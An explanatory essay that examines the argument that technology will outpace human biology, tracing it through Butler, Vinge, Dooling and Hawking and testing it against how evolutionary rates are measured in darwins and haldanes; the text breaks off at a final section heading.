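# Biological and Technological Evolution Compared: The Rate-of-Change Argument and Its Limits

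## The argument and its history

According to the rate-of-change argument, machines will eventually exceed human abilities, and people will have no way of catching up, because technology changes faster than human biology. Machines improve over years or decades, while human bodies and brains take many thousands of years to change much. The argument appears in a newspaper letter of 1863, a Victorian satirical novel, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, a humorous book about computers and several interviews with the physicist Stephen Hawking. All of them borrow a few ideas from biology.

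### Evolution in animals and in tools

Biological evolution is change in a population's inherited traits over generations. A generation is the average time from the birth of parents to the birth of their offspring, which is weeks for a fruit fly and decades for a person. Natural selection is the part of this change that happens because organisms with certain inherited traits leave more offspring than others, and it fits organisms to their surroundings.

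One of the plainest early accounts of natural selection comes from Samuel Butler, an English novelist who in 1862 was still a young sheep farmer in New Zealand. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his colonial journalism, includes a dialogue in which an admirer of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* explains the book to a friend who disliked it. His example is the cats that arrived with European settlers. At first they multiply, because quail are plentiful and nothing hunts cats. Then food runs short, and the weaker and less cunning cats starve while the others live to breed. Kittens mostly resemble their parents but differ from them slightly, and some of those differences pass to the next litter, so a small advantage in one cat can spread through its descendants. Darwin found the dialogue and sent it to a magazine editor, praising its "clear and accurate"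 view of his theory.

The example also shows why natural selection is slow. Each round of selection takes about a generation and can only favour variants that already exist. Butler's speaker found it unbelievable that the camel and the pig could have grown so different in six thousand years, but quite credible that they had done so in six hundred million.

A lineage is a line of descent in which each member derives from an earlier one. Cats form lineages, and so, more loosely, do clocks, through the knowledge that people pass on about making them. Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, including how to make tools. It doesn't require anyone to be born or die, so a watchmaker who finds a better mechanism can teach it to an apprentice the following week.

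### Butler on both sides

On 13 June 1863, six months after the dialogue, Butler wrote to the same Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius and applied Darwin's scheme to machinery. He began with the lever, which he took to be the common ancestor of all machines, and moved on to the machinery of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He wrote that the mechanical world had advanced with "gigantic strides" in comparison with "the slow progress of the animal and vegetable kingdom". Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. Every day they gave machines more of the self-regulating power that would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humanity, and he thought machine supremacy was "simply a question of time".

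Butler's letter contains no measurements. He compares the lever with the steamship without counting the years between them or following any one property from the first to the second. In his other example of progress, the watch that descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, the machine became smaller. A good part of his fear was about dependence on machines, and machines that improved slowly, or had stopped improving, could justify it just as well. He wrote that more men every day were working as slaves to their machines, and that if destroying the machines had already become impossible, then the servitude had begun.

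Some readers still take the letter as prophecy. In 2025, Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* relayed an Ars Technica article that read it this way. But Butler himself published a second piece in July 1865, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, a tipsy meditation), which called it a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect them to triumph over mankind. It described machines as extra limbs. The umbrella, the pocket-book and the railway train all extend the bodies of the people who use them. Butler argued that a bee cannot add limbs to itself, so its way of life changes only as fast as its body does. Without tools, people too would have advanced "no faster than other animals advance".

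Butler still held that machines develop faster than living things, but he drew the opposite conclusion. If machines are part of us, their rapid development is also ours, and they cannot overtake us. He added that these mechanical limbs go to whoever can pay for them, and so, half-jokingly, he called the rich and the poor the two real varieties of the human race.

Samuel Butler raised the alarm again in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In *The Book of the Machines*, a philosopher from an imaginary country puts rough figures to the argument. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, points to how far machines have come in the last thousand, and asks what they will become if the world lasts another twenty million. He expects the objection that machines show hardly a trace of consciousness, and replies that anyone who had seen the young Earth, a hot ball with a cooling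 crust, would have wrongly sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. He says he fears none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different".

In 1863 Butler had allowed that people might go on improving as the well-kept domestic animals of the machines. The philosopher of *Erewhon* adds the premise that we cannot count on any "corresponding advance" in human intellect or strength to offset the machines' development. His calculation extends a trend over a period twenty thousand times as long as the one in which he observed it, and he offers no reason why the trend should hold for so long.

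### Vinge on thought and natural selection

Butler had compared machines with animals, but the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compared ways of solving problems. Animals can adapt and even invent, he reasoned, but often no faster than natural selection, in which solutions are tested on live animals and the failures die. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads and discard bad ideas without acting on them, so they can solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". Computers would run the same kind of simulation much faster still, and Vinge expected the resulting break with the human past to be as deep as the one between people and other animals.

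"Thousands of times" is an illustration, and Vinge gives no data for it. But unlike the philosopher of *Erewhon*, he gives a reason for the speed to continue. An intelligence greater than ours can invent a still more intelligent successor, in less time than the last one took. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who had described this in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge called the event the Singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

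He based those dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he explained how they might prove wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, the hardware of the early 1990s could have been ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. Hardware progress might then level off before any machine woke up.

Two of Vinge's asides bear on the argument more than his dates do. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and wondered whether a thousand years of dog experience would ever add up to one human insight. He evidently thought not, and if he was right, a mind can become faster without becoming more able. He also thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence themselves by working ever more closely with computers, an idea that recalls Butler's view of machines as extra limbs. Vinge called this intelligence amplification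 and guessed that it would be easier than building a mind from nothing.

### Dooling's appliances and orangutans

In 2008, fifteen years after Vinge's talk, the American novelist Richard Dooling retold the story for a general audience in *Rapture for the Geeks*. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, humans took millions of years to develop opposable thumbs, while computers go from megabytes to gigabytes in five years and went from the invention of the PC to the Internet in less than fifteen. At this accelerating rate, AI should surpass human intelligence in "seven to thirty-seven years", depending on whom one asks. Counted from 2008, that means between 2015 and 2045.

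The opposable thumb was a new trait that let its owners do things they could not do before, while the move from megabytes to gigabytes gave computers a thousand times more of something they already had. The contrast is vivid, but it provides no common unit for measuring the two changes.

Dooling gave a more careful calculation in Catholic World Report's *Awaiting the Rupture*, an interview about the book. He used the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that a human brain runs at about 10 petaflops, a petaflop being a million billion arithmetic operations per second. As of June 2007, IBM's Blue Gene/P computer ran at about one. Dooling then applied Moore's law, the observation that the computing power available at a given price doubles about every two years. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or 6.6 years, which gives a date of early 2014, within Dooling's range of 2013 to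 2015.

That calculation omits human evolution, which could add nothing noticeable in seven years. The date depends only on how far ahead the brain starts and how fast the machines improve. But the calculation gives a date only for raw computing power. When the interviewer asked whether there is a gap between computing power and intelligence, Dooling said he suspected there is, though he allowed that this might be wishful thinking.

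Ryan Sayre Patrico pressed the same doubt much harder in *The Attack of the Machines*, his review of the book in First Things. He argued that human and computer intelligence differ in kind, so no amount of improvement will turn one into the other, because nobody can program consciousness or free will. Even if he is right about that, a machine might outperform people at many tasks without having either. Patrico found Dooling more persuasive on dependence, the worry from Butler's letter that a society could come to rely on its machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide.

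The publisher's description quotes Dooling as writing that to compare human evolution with technological evolution is "worse than apples and oranges: It's appliances versus orangutans." The description doesn't include the surrounding passage, and the line can be read in two ways. Dooling may mean that technology evolves so much faster than humans that they have no hope of keeping up. Or he may be conceding that the two shouldn't be compared at all, since people say "apples and oranges" of things that have no common measure.

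The publisher's other sentences, about machines that "are evolving much faster than we are", suggest that the joke is about speed. A Barnes & Noble note on *Rapture for the Geeks* words the joke slightly differently ("appliances and orangutans") and says that Dooling "admits" it, which sounds more like a concession, but the sentence just before is about how slow human evolution looks. Neither source settles what Dooling meant. The difference matters because the joke is a short version of the rate-of-change argument if it is about speed, but an objection to that argument if it is a concession.

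### Hawking's two eighteens

In 2014 Stephen Hawking told the Financial Times (*Hawking warns on rise of the machines*) that genetic engineering could improve the human race. But he said it would take about 18 years before anyone saw the benefits, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. Humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. He had been using both figures for more than a decade. In an interview with the German magazine *Focus* shortly before his book *The Universe in a Nutshell* (2001) came out, reported by IT World Canada, he explained that 18 years is a generation, the time it takes to find out what a change to the genes has done.

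Hawking grants that people could deliberately redesign their own DNA rather than rely on natural selection, and says that even this is too slow. That gives him a better case than Butler or Dooling for claiming that people cannot keep up. He had been more hopeful in the *Focus* interview, where he recommended genetic engineering so that biological systems could stay ahead of electronic ones. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil rejected that advice. He argued that people might well engineer smarter humans, but that a brain built from DNA would always be very slow compared with what an AI could become.

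The 18 months, however, is the time computers take to double their capacity, while the 18 years is the wait to see the results of one round of genetic changes. In 18 years, a computer that doubles its capacity every 18 months doubles it twelve times, an increase by a factor of 4,096. If the doubling time is two years, the figure Tech Monitor quotes from a talk Hawking gave at a Google conference, there are nine doublings and the factor is 512. Neither factor can be compared with the genetic improvement, because Hawking did not say how much more intelligent the engineered children would be.

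Like Vinge, he expected machines to take over their own improvement. He said a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate". Ingram, a reporter at Imperial College London, presented this statement alongside an introduction to AI by Murray Shanahan, one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook.

Hawking also drew a different lesson from the slowness of evolution. In his last book, he wrote that there is "no time to wait for Darwinian evolution" to improve our minds and characters, a line quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). He expected some people to edit their genes illegally and outpace everyone else. In this version of the argument, the slow pace of natural selection is a reason to stop relying on it, and humans are overtaken by other humans.

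### Five premises and two conclusions

These writers did not set their reasoning out line by line, and they would not all have signed the same version. Between them, though, they rely on five premises:

1. Human biology changes slowly.
2. Technology changes fast.
3. Both changes fit on one scale, so that one rate can be higher than the other.
4. Movement along that scale is progress in ability.
5. The technological rate will continue.

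From these they draw two conclusions. The first is that machines will overtake people. The second is that people cannot keep up.

The two conclusions need different support, though they are easy to confuse. The first depends little on premise 1, as Dooling's sum shows. Even if human abilities were improving fairly quickly, machines that improved faster would still pass them, only later. The second conclusion depends heavily on premise 1 and needs more than that premise provides. It requires ruling out every faster way for people to improve, including Vinge's partnerships with computers, the extra limbs in Butler's second article, and gene editing, which Hawking did try to rule out.

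Most of the writing in this literature concerns premises 1 and 2, which are the easiest to grant. Premise 5 is a forecast. Butler's philosopher assumed it, while Vinge and Hawking based it on the expectation that machines will design better machines. Dooling's own doubt about computing power and intelligence applies to premise 4, as does Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed.

Premise 3 usually goes unstated. A forecast based on technology changing faster than biology needs a quantity that both possess and a unit for its rate of change. Skirt lengths change faster than mountain ranges, for example, but that doesn't support a forecast that one will overtake the other, because the two changes share no scale. To compare technology with biology, Butler used strides, Dooling's publisher used thumbs and gigabytes, and Hawking used a waiting time and a doubling time.

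## How a rate of evolution is measured

In 1949, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested a unit for rates of evolution, the darwin. It can measure change in the size of anything, from a horse's tooth to a computer's memory. But it doesn't by itself provide the common scale required for premise 3, because rates of evolution depend heavily on the length of time between measurements. Biologists find much higher rates over a few years than over a few million, and the popular comparisons compare technological change over years with biological change over millions of years.

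### Darwins and haldanes

A trait that changes by a factor of *e*, about 2.718, in a million years is changing at one darwin. To work out a rate, take the natural logarithm (ln) of the trait's average size at the start, x₁, and at the end, x₂. Then divide the difference by the time between them, Δt, in millions of years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Suppose the average length of a tooth in some line of mammals grows from 10 to 11 millimetres in 100,000 years. The natural logarithms of the two lengths differ by 0.095 and the time is 0.1 million years, so the rate is 0.95 darwins. A tooth that grew from 100 to 110 millimetres in the same time would have the same rate, because the difference in logarithms depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. Haldane's own example was the horse. Philip Gingerich's *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (2001) reports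 that Haldane put its rate at about 40 millidarwins (0.04 darwins), or roughly 4% in a million years.

Haldane saw a drawback in his unit. Selection works generation by generation, and its raw material is the variation among individuals living at the same time. An extra centimetre is a large change in a population whose members are all nearly the same height, and a small one where heights vary widely. Gingerich therefore counts time in generations and divides the change by the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average. He named the resulting unit the haldane:

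rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (s × number of generations)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the measurements. Gingerich illustrated the calculation with the heights of his students, who were on average about a centimetre taller than his own generation. The average logarithm of height (in centimetres) rose from 5.140 to 5.145, and the standard deviation was 0.05. The change was therefore a tenth of a standard deviation in one generation, or 0.1 haldanes.

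Gingerich didn't claim that this change was evolution, since better food could explain it. But if a generation lasts 25 years, a change of one centimetre in a generation is a rate of 200 darwins, which is 5,000 times the rate for Haldane's horses. Most of that difference arises because one rate is measured over 25 years and the other over millions of years.

Both units apply only within a lineage, meaning that the population at the end must descend from the one at the start. Otherwise, the figure describes one group replacing another. The trait must also be measurable as a quantity. The opposable thumb in the publisher's description of Dooling's book, for example, has no rate in darwins until someone measures a dimension of it, such as its length.

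The haldane also requires a standard deviation and a generation length, which are hard to obtain outside biology. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) used darwins to compare artefacts with animals, because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and it is unclear what would count as a generation of pots.

Rates in darwins can also mislead when biologists compare changes in length with changes in volume or weight. If an animal grows without changing shape, its volume increases as the cube of its length, so a 10% increase in length produces a 33% increase in volume (1.1³ = 1.331). Because the logarithm of a cube is three times the logarithm of the original number, the same growth yields three times as many darwins when a biologist measures volume or weight instead of length.

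Haldanes avoid this problem because the standard deviation of the logarithms is also three times as large for volume as for length, so the factor of three cancels. Gingerich's figures fit this rule, since he used a standard deviation of 0.05 for human height and 0.15 for mammal body weight. Rates in darwins have to be compared length with length and volume with volume, and it isn't obvious which of these computer memory resembles.

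### Why short intervals give high rates

In 1983 Gingerich gathered rates of evolution from sources ranging from laboratory experiments to the fossil record, and plotted each against the time interval it covered. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) recount in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* that the intervals spanned seven orders of magnitude and that the shortest ones gave the highest rates. Later collections of rates show the same effect.

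Shorter intervals also give faster rates within the fossil record, where a short interval can lie many millions of years in the past. Harmon and colleagues therefore doubt that the effect is due to evolution speeding up in recent times, from which most of the short intervals come.

Part of the explanation is that traits change direction. Beaks that lengthen in a run of dry years may shorten again in wet ones, and a biologist who compares only the start with the end misses most of the movement. Gingerich simulated this with three imaginary traits, each of which moved by a tenth of a standard deviation in every generation. He found that the measured rate R follows a simple formula,

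R = r × I⁻ᵐ

in which r is the true rate per generation, I is the interval in generations, and m depends on how often the trait turns round. For a trait that always moves the same way, m is 0. It is 1/2 for a trait that moves in a random direction each time, because the distance from the starting point then grows only as the square root of time. For a trait that goes up and down by turns, m is 1, since it never ends up more than one step from where it began. With a true rate of 0.1 haldanes, the formula gives these measured rates:

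| Movement of the trait | Over 1 generation | Over 100 generations | Over 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same way | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Up and down by turns | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

All three traits are equally busy, but over 10,000 generations one of them appears to evolve ten thousand times faster than another.

Real animals behave in much the same way. The geneticist D. S. Falconer bred mice for 23 generations, choosing the heaviest as parents in six lines, the lightest in six others, and parents at random in six more. Gingerich plotted the measured rate against the interval on logarithmic scales, where the slope, −m, shows how fast the rate falls as the interval grows. The slope was −0.24 for the lines bred for large size and −0.15 for those bred for small size. For the lines without selection it was −0.84, much closer to the slope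 for the trait that goes up and down.

A steady trend in one direction thus removes most of the effect. Harmon and colleagues treat darwins and haldanes as estimates of an underlying rate only where a trait follows such a trend. Computer memory that grows year after year comes much closer to a steady trend than most animal traits do.

Traits also have bounds. The least shrew, one of the smallest living mammals, weighs about 3 grams, and the blue whale, the largest, weighs about 100 tonnes. Gingerich takes these weights as physiological limits and says that mammals have never gone far beyond them. A lineage that evolved from the shrew's weight to the whale's in 60 million years would average less than 0.3 darwins, even if it sometimes changed much faster. Yet at a steady rate of a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, the same change would take only about a thousand generations.

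Gingerich estimated that even if body size changed by random steps, mammals that began at a medium size would have spread across the whole range of mammal sizes in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the generations since the modern groups of mammals appeared. After that, they would have had no new sizes to evolve into, so the long-term rate is very weak evidence of how fast mammals can change.

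The arithmetic of a rate adds to the effect, because the time interval is also the number one divides by. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, work this out for graphs with logarithmic scales. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so its logarithm is the logarithm of the change minus the logarithm of the time. It follows that

slope of rate against time = slope of change against time − 1

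If the amount of change does not depend on elapsed time, the slope of change is 0 and the slope of the rate is −1. If change is proportional to time, the rate is constant. Rates would be higher over longer intervals only if change accelerated, and De Lisle and Svensson doubt that many evolutionary processes could sustain that for long.

The choice of cases may also contribute. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected in 1984 that Gingerich's pattern was a "psychological and mathematical artifact". He pointed out that palaeontologists compare two fossils only if they look alike enough to belong to the same series, and so leave out the lineages that changed the most over long periods.

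### Evolution or measurement error?

*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) instead attributes the higher rates found over short intervals to measurement error. Every measurement contains some error, and the error is no larger when two measurements are a million years apart than when they are one year apart. If error alone makes two averages differ by 1%, the apparent rate of evolution is about 10,000 darwins over one year but only 0.01 darwins over a million years.

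To see how much of the pattern might arise this way, they described the measured rate with three terms:

rate = h/t + mt + b

The first term is a fixed amount of noise, h, divided by the time t. The other two describe the underlying rate, which may be constant (b) or rise or fall steadily with the length of the interval (m, which is unrelated to Gingerich's m). O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted this formula to five collections of data, including Gingerich's rates from 1983 and thousands of rates of change in body size. The others covered changes in DNA and the formation and extinction of species. In every collection, the best version of the formula included the noise term, which accounted for much of the rate at short intervals.

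They then tried a cruder test on the 5,886 observations in the body-size data. They randomly reassigned the amounts of change to different time intervals, so a summer's change in water fleas could be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. Fitted to this scrambled data, the formula still explained an average of 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% when fitted to the real data. They concluded that noise drives nearly all of the observed pattern.

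The test shows that the amount of change in these data has very little to do with the time that passed. Measurement error would produce that result, but so would real changes in traits that fluctuate within limits, like the body sizes of Gingerich's mammals, and shuffling the data doesn't reveal which is responsible. O'Meara and Beaulieu also define noise broadly enough to include differences that an animal's surroundings cause during its lifetime, which are real changes even though its offspring don't inherit them.

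De Lisle and Svensson accept that measurement error contributes to the pattern, as one cause among several. They simulated populations in which natural selection kept pulling a trait back towards a fixed best value. Even without measurement error, the slope of the rate was about −1 over long periods, close to the −1.02 in the real body-size data.

They also examined 302 records of change within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish. No change could have accumulated from parents to offspring in that time, yet rates were again higher over shorter intervals, with a slope statistically indistinguishable from −1. A rate that falls as the interval lengthens is therefore not evidence that evolution has occurred. They advise plotting the amount of change itself against time. When they did this for body size, the amount was largely unrelated to the interval except over the longest spans.

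Other biologists think that the pattern carries information about evolution. Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution*, points out that a slope of −1 in fossil series implies that changes over a hundred years are as large as those over a hundred thousand. Over still longer spans, he argues, the slope moves towards −1/2, as it would if traits wandered at random. De Lisle and Svensson tested his proposal on the body-size data and got slopes of −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23 for short, medium and long intervals. The curve flattens over the long intervals, but the slopes don't match his. Harmon and colleagues describe tests from 2001, also based on shuffling, in which Michael Kinnison and Andrew Hendry found a stronger pattern than error would produce.

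The dispute is still open, but under any of these explanations a rate over five years is not comparable to a rate over three million years, so the basic lesson for the rate-of-change argument stands. If O'Meara and Beaulieu are right, a good part of the high biological rates measured over short intervals is error. Some fast change is certainly real, though. Falconer's large mice gained about 0.11 standard deviations per generation whether Gingerich measured them over one generation or over three, and random error wouldn't keep adding up in the same direction.

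### A gigabyte against a brain

According to Penguin Random House's description of Dooling's book, computers went from megabytes to gigabytes in five years, a thousandfold increase. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, and five years is 0.000005 million years. Dividing the logarithm by the time gives about 1.4 million darwins.

The publisher compared this with the opposable thumb, but brain volume is easier to measure and more relevant. If we assume, as a round figure, that our ancestors' brains tripled in volume in three million years, the rate is 0.37 darwins, since the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. The rate for memory is about 3.8 million times higher. Changing the assumed brain growth has little effect on this comparison. If the brain had only doubled, the ratio would be about 6 million, and if it had quadrupled, about 3 million. Converting the volume to a length makes more difference,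 because it lowers the brain's rate to 0.12 darwins and raises the ratio to 11 million.

All of these ratios compare intervals of very different lengths, one of them 600,000 times as long as the other. Under a rule Gingerich later gave in *Rates of Evolution* (2019), two rates are comparable only if they are measured over the same length of time or the same amount of change.

To use the same length of time, we need a biological rate over five years. Human brains can't supply one, since five years is only a fraction of a human generation, so a typical animal trait has to stand in for them. Perreault fitted a line to 503 biological rates, and it can be written as

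ln(rate) = −1.378 − 0.793 × ln(Δt)

with the rate in darwins and Δt in millions of years. For five years, ln(Δt) is −12.21, so ln(rate) is 8.30 and the rate is about 4,000 darwins. That sounds enormous, but it amounts to a change of 2% in five years. Memory is now only about 340 times faster. Matching the intervals has shrunk the ratio by a factor of 11,000.

The same line also shows that the human brain evolved at least as fast as a typical animal trait. Over three million years, the line gives a rate of 0.11 darwins for a typical trait, while the brain's rate, measured by volume, was 0.37. If most of the traits behind the line were lengths, the fairer figure for the brain is 0.12, its rate converted to a length, which is about average.

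The figure of 340 is not a reliable estimate of the true ratio, though. Many of the fastest biological rates come from animals that live for only months, which makes biology look too fast for a comparison with humans, who breed far more slowly. Measurement error may also have inflated the 4,000 darwins.

The ratio also changes with the interval, even if memory keeps growing at the same pace. It is about 96 over one year and about 2,100 over fifty years, because steady growth has the same rate over any interval, while the rate for animal traits falls as the interval lengthens. Any figure for how many times faster technology changes than biology is therefore incomplete without the period it covers.

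Gingerich's rule also allows a comparison over the same amount of change instead of the same length of time. At Dooling's pace, memory triples in nine and a half months, while the brain took three million years to triple, so the ratio is again 3.8 million. Both ratios are valid. The smaller one compares how much each thing changes in five years, and the larger one compares how long each takes to triple. The larger ratio is more relevant to whether people could keep up with machines, because a lineage that changes by 2% in five years and then changes back has made no net change.

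Even so, the example exaggerates the speed of technological change. The Los Angeles Times (2005) published a list of doubling times in which the amount of memory a dollar could buy doubled every 15 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 16 in five years and take more than twelve years to grow a thousandfold. The publisher's phrase doesn't specify whether the computers cost the same, so the two figures may not describe quite the same thing. But with the newspaper's figure, the five-year ratio drops from 340 to about 140. The ratio also depends on which quantity is chosen, since the same list had the number of engineers in the United States doubling every ten years, which is only about 17 times the typical animal rate.

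Whatever interval is chosen, comparing brain volume with computer memory capacity compares the size of an organ with the capability of a machine. The proper counterpart to brain volume is the volume of the computer, and many machines, like the watch in Butler's letter, have become smaller as they improved. Memory capacity would have to be compared with how much a brain can store, and a threefold increase in brain volume doesn't show how much that grew.

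Premise 3 is true in a weak sense, since darwins put both rates on one scale. But to show that one thing will overtake another, one must measure the same quantity in both and know how far apart they started. A ratio of darwins provides neither a common quantity nor the starting gap. Dooling's petaflop calculation provided both, at least if one accepts Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, because it counted operations per second on both sides.

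## How fast artefacts, animals and humans have changed

Computer memory is unusual because most things people make, from cooking pots to cars, have no property that doubles every couple of years. When Perreault compared the speed of cultural and biological evolution in 2012, he could find only anecdotal evidence that culture was faster, and some anecdotes suggested the opposite. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used small stone blades for at least 3,000 years. Yet biologists can see Darwin's finches on the Galápagos Islands change from one year to the next.

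### Arrowheads and pots

Perreault compared 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature with 503 rates for living and fossil animals from existing collections. Arrowheads and spear points make up a large share of the artefacts. The rest include cooking pots, clay pipes, glass beads, window panes, printers' type and Iroquois longhouses. Each artefact rate describes a single dimension, such as the length of a point or the thickness of a pot's wall. Perreault ignored the direction of change, so a decrease in size counts as much as an increase.

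On a plain average, the artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187. The fastest rate of all, nearly 615,000 darwins, came from iron and steel points in Saskatchewan, and it was about twice the fastest animal rate. But these averages mix short intervals with long ones, and Perreault found that artefacts, like animals, have higher rates over shorter intervals. He therefore fitted a line to each group. The line for artefacts is

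ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 × ln(Δt)

with Δt in millions of years, as before. The line for animals has a steeper slope, −0.793, so the two groups move apart as the interval grows:

| Interval | Typical artefact | Typical animal trait | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) | 1.5 |
| 5 years | about 8,300 darwins (4.2%) | about 4,000 darwins (2.0%) | 2.1 |
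| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42%) | 61 darwins (6%) | 5.7 |

Perreault gives the rates for one year and a thousand years, and the figures for five years follow from his lines. The lines meet at an interval of a month or two, over which both groups change by about 1%.

Artefacts change faster than animal traits, but the lead is modest over the few years that popular comparisons usually cover. Over five years, a typical artefact changes about twice as fast as a typical animal trait. The computer memory in the publisher's description of Dooling's book grew at 1.4 million darwins, about 170 times faster than a typical artefact. Most of the gap in that comparison therefore comes from computer memory growing much faster than other artefacts.

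Perreault suggested that the line may be steeper for animals because some of their fast change over short intervals is plasticity, meaning change that an animal's surroundings cause during its lifetime without changing its genes. Plastic changes can happen quickly, but they don't accumulate from one generation to the next. If they inflate the short-term animal rates, the true lead of artefacts over one or five years is larger than in the table.

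He also checked whether generation length affected the result. He assumed a human generation of 20 years and recalculated every rate as change per generation, leaving out the fossils because their generation lengths are uncertain. Measured this way, artefacts changed faster than animals over every interval, and by a much wider margin than before. His fitted lines imply that artefacts changed about 35 times as much per generation as animals over intervals of one year, and about 40 times as much over intervals of a thousand years.

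A good part of that increase comes from the conversion. If a pot and a moth change equally fast per year, and the moth breeds once a year, the pot changes 20 times faster per generation only because a human generation lasts about 20 years. The conversion still makes sense for Perreault's question of how culture helps a long-lived species adapt. He concluded that culture lets people change over periods normally open only to short-lived animals, while keeping their large brains and long childhoods.

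Perreault's sample probably leaves out some of the fastest cultural change, as he noted. He tried to use only cases in which the same population seemed to have stayed in one place, but when pots change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters adopted a new style or new people moved in.

The larger limitations are that nearly all of Perreault's objects predate modern industry and that all the measurements are sizes. A pot with a thinner wall may be better, worse or merely more fashionable. Perreault left open whether his results extend to languages, institutions or the performance of information technology.

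They do cast doubt on the common impression that human culture has been speeding up. Archaeologists usually have longer gaps between their measurements for older periods, and longer gaps produce lower rates, so material culture would seem to accelerate towards the present even if it didn't. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) responds to this problem by suggesting that years may be a poor unit for measuring cultural change. People in cities and on fast networks exchange far more ideas in a year than Neolithic farmers did, so the modern pace would look much slower if one could measure it per exchange instead of per year. Exchanges may be the better measure for explaining cultural change, but a forecast that machines will overtake people by a certain date has to use years.

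### Pop songs and finches

In 2020, a team led by Ben Lambert of Imperial College London compared modern culture with animals and got a different answer. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes the four kinds of artefact that they studied:

| Artefacts | Number | Period | Examples of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in the US Billboard Hot 100 | 17,094 | 1960–2010 | loud guitar, smooth harmonies |
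| American, Irish and English novels | 2,203 | 1840–1890 | topics such as grief or the English aristocracy |
| Clinical articles in the *British Medical Journal* | 170,577 | 1960–2008 | medical subjects |
| Petrol and diesel cars sold in the US | 2,210 | 1950–2010 | engine power, wheelbase |

For the animals, the team used well-known long-term studies of Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail, covering more than 300,000 individuals in all, according to Cosmos. They measured rates of change in both the artefacts and the animals in haldanes, and concluded that cultural artefacts "do not generally evolve faster than animal populations", as quoted by ZME Science.

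The team's explanation is that something holds most cultural traits in place. Otherwise, the average song would drift further and further from where it began, as a randomly changing trait does. But about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to a long-run average, ZME Science reports. Leroi gives the example of guitar rock. When it has been scarce in the charts for a while, it sounds fresh again, so musicians copy it until listeners tire of it and it fades. Such traits move a lot but change little overall, much like Gingerich's imaginary trait that alternately rises and falls.

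This kind of stability can end abruptly. Cosmos quotes the researchers as saying that the forces that have shaped the petrol engine for over a century will vanish once cars stop running on petrol. Fifty years of steady wheelbases are therefore a poor guide to what happens after such a change.

Perreault disagrees with Lambert's team less than their headline results suggest, partly because they used different animals. Biologists had studied Lambert's finches, moths and snails because they hoped to see evolution within a few decades, and the team regarded these animals as close to the upper limit of how fast animals evolve. Perreault used a broad mix of animals. On Perreault's lines, a typical artefact changes about three times as fast as a typical animal trait over fifty years, roughly the length of Lambert's series. Choosing animals that evolved three times as fast as usual would eliminate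 that difference.

The choice of unit also affects the comparison. Suppose that cars become 2% longer over a decade and finches' beaks 1% longer. In darwins, the cars have changed twice as fast. But if cars typically differ from their average length by 10% and beaks by 5%, both averages have moved by a fifth of a standard deviation. With generations of equal length, the two rates in haldanes are the same. Anything that varies as much as a year's hit songs has to change a great deal to have a high rate in haldanes.

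The two sides argued about the choice of generation length in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020). Perreault objected that the animals in Lambert's study breed about once a year. He said the relevant question is how fast culture evolves compared with the biology of a species with generations as long as ours. He added that if human culture keeps up with fast-breeding animals, that supports his own finding. Leroi replied that if the offspring of a song are the songs it inspires, a generation of about one year is reasonable for songs as well.

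Both have a point, because they answer different questions. Leroi wanted to know whether songs evolve the way animals do, so a song's own generation is the natural unit of time. The rate-of-change argument compares technology with human biology, so Perreault's comparison is the relevant one. Leroi agreed that even the slowest-changing cultural objects evolve faster than human biology.

He also acknowledged a large gap in the data, which included no computers or mobile phones. He said the team would "almost certainly" have found very fast change if they could have studied computers. ZME Science points out that even for cars, they measured horsepower but not computing power. Most cars of 1950 had no computer, so there is no starting value for calculating a rate. Measuring only traits present from the start leaves out new ones, which are often what people mean when they say technology changes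 fast. Thomas Talhelm, a behavioural scientist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the answer may depend on what counts as evolution, or as a breakthrough.

### Wild animals and plants today

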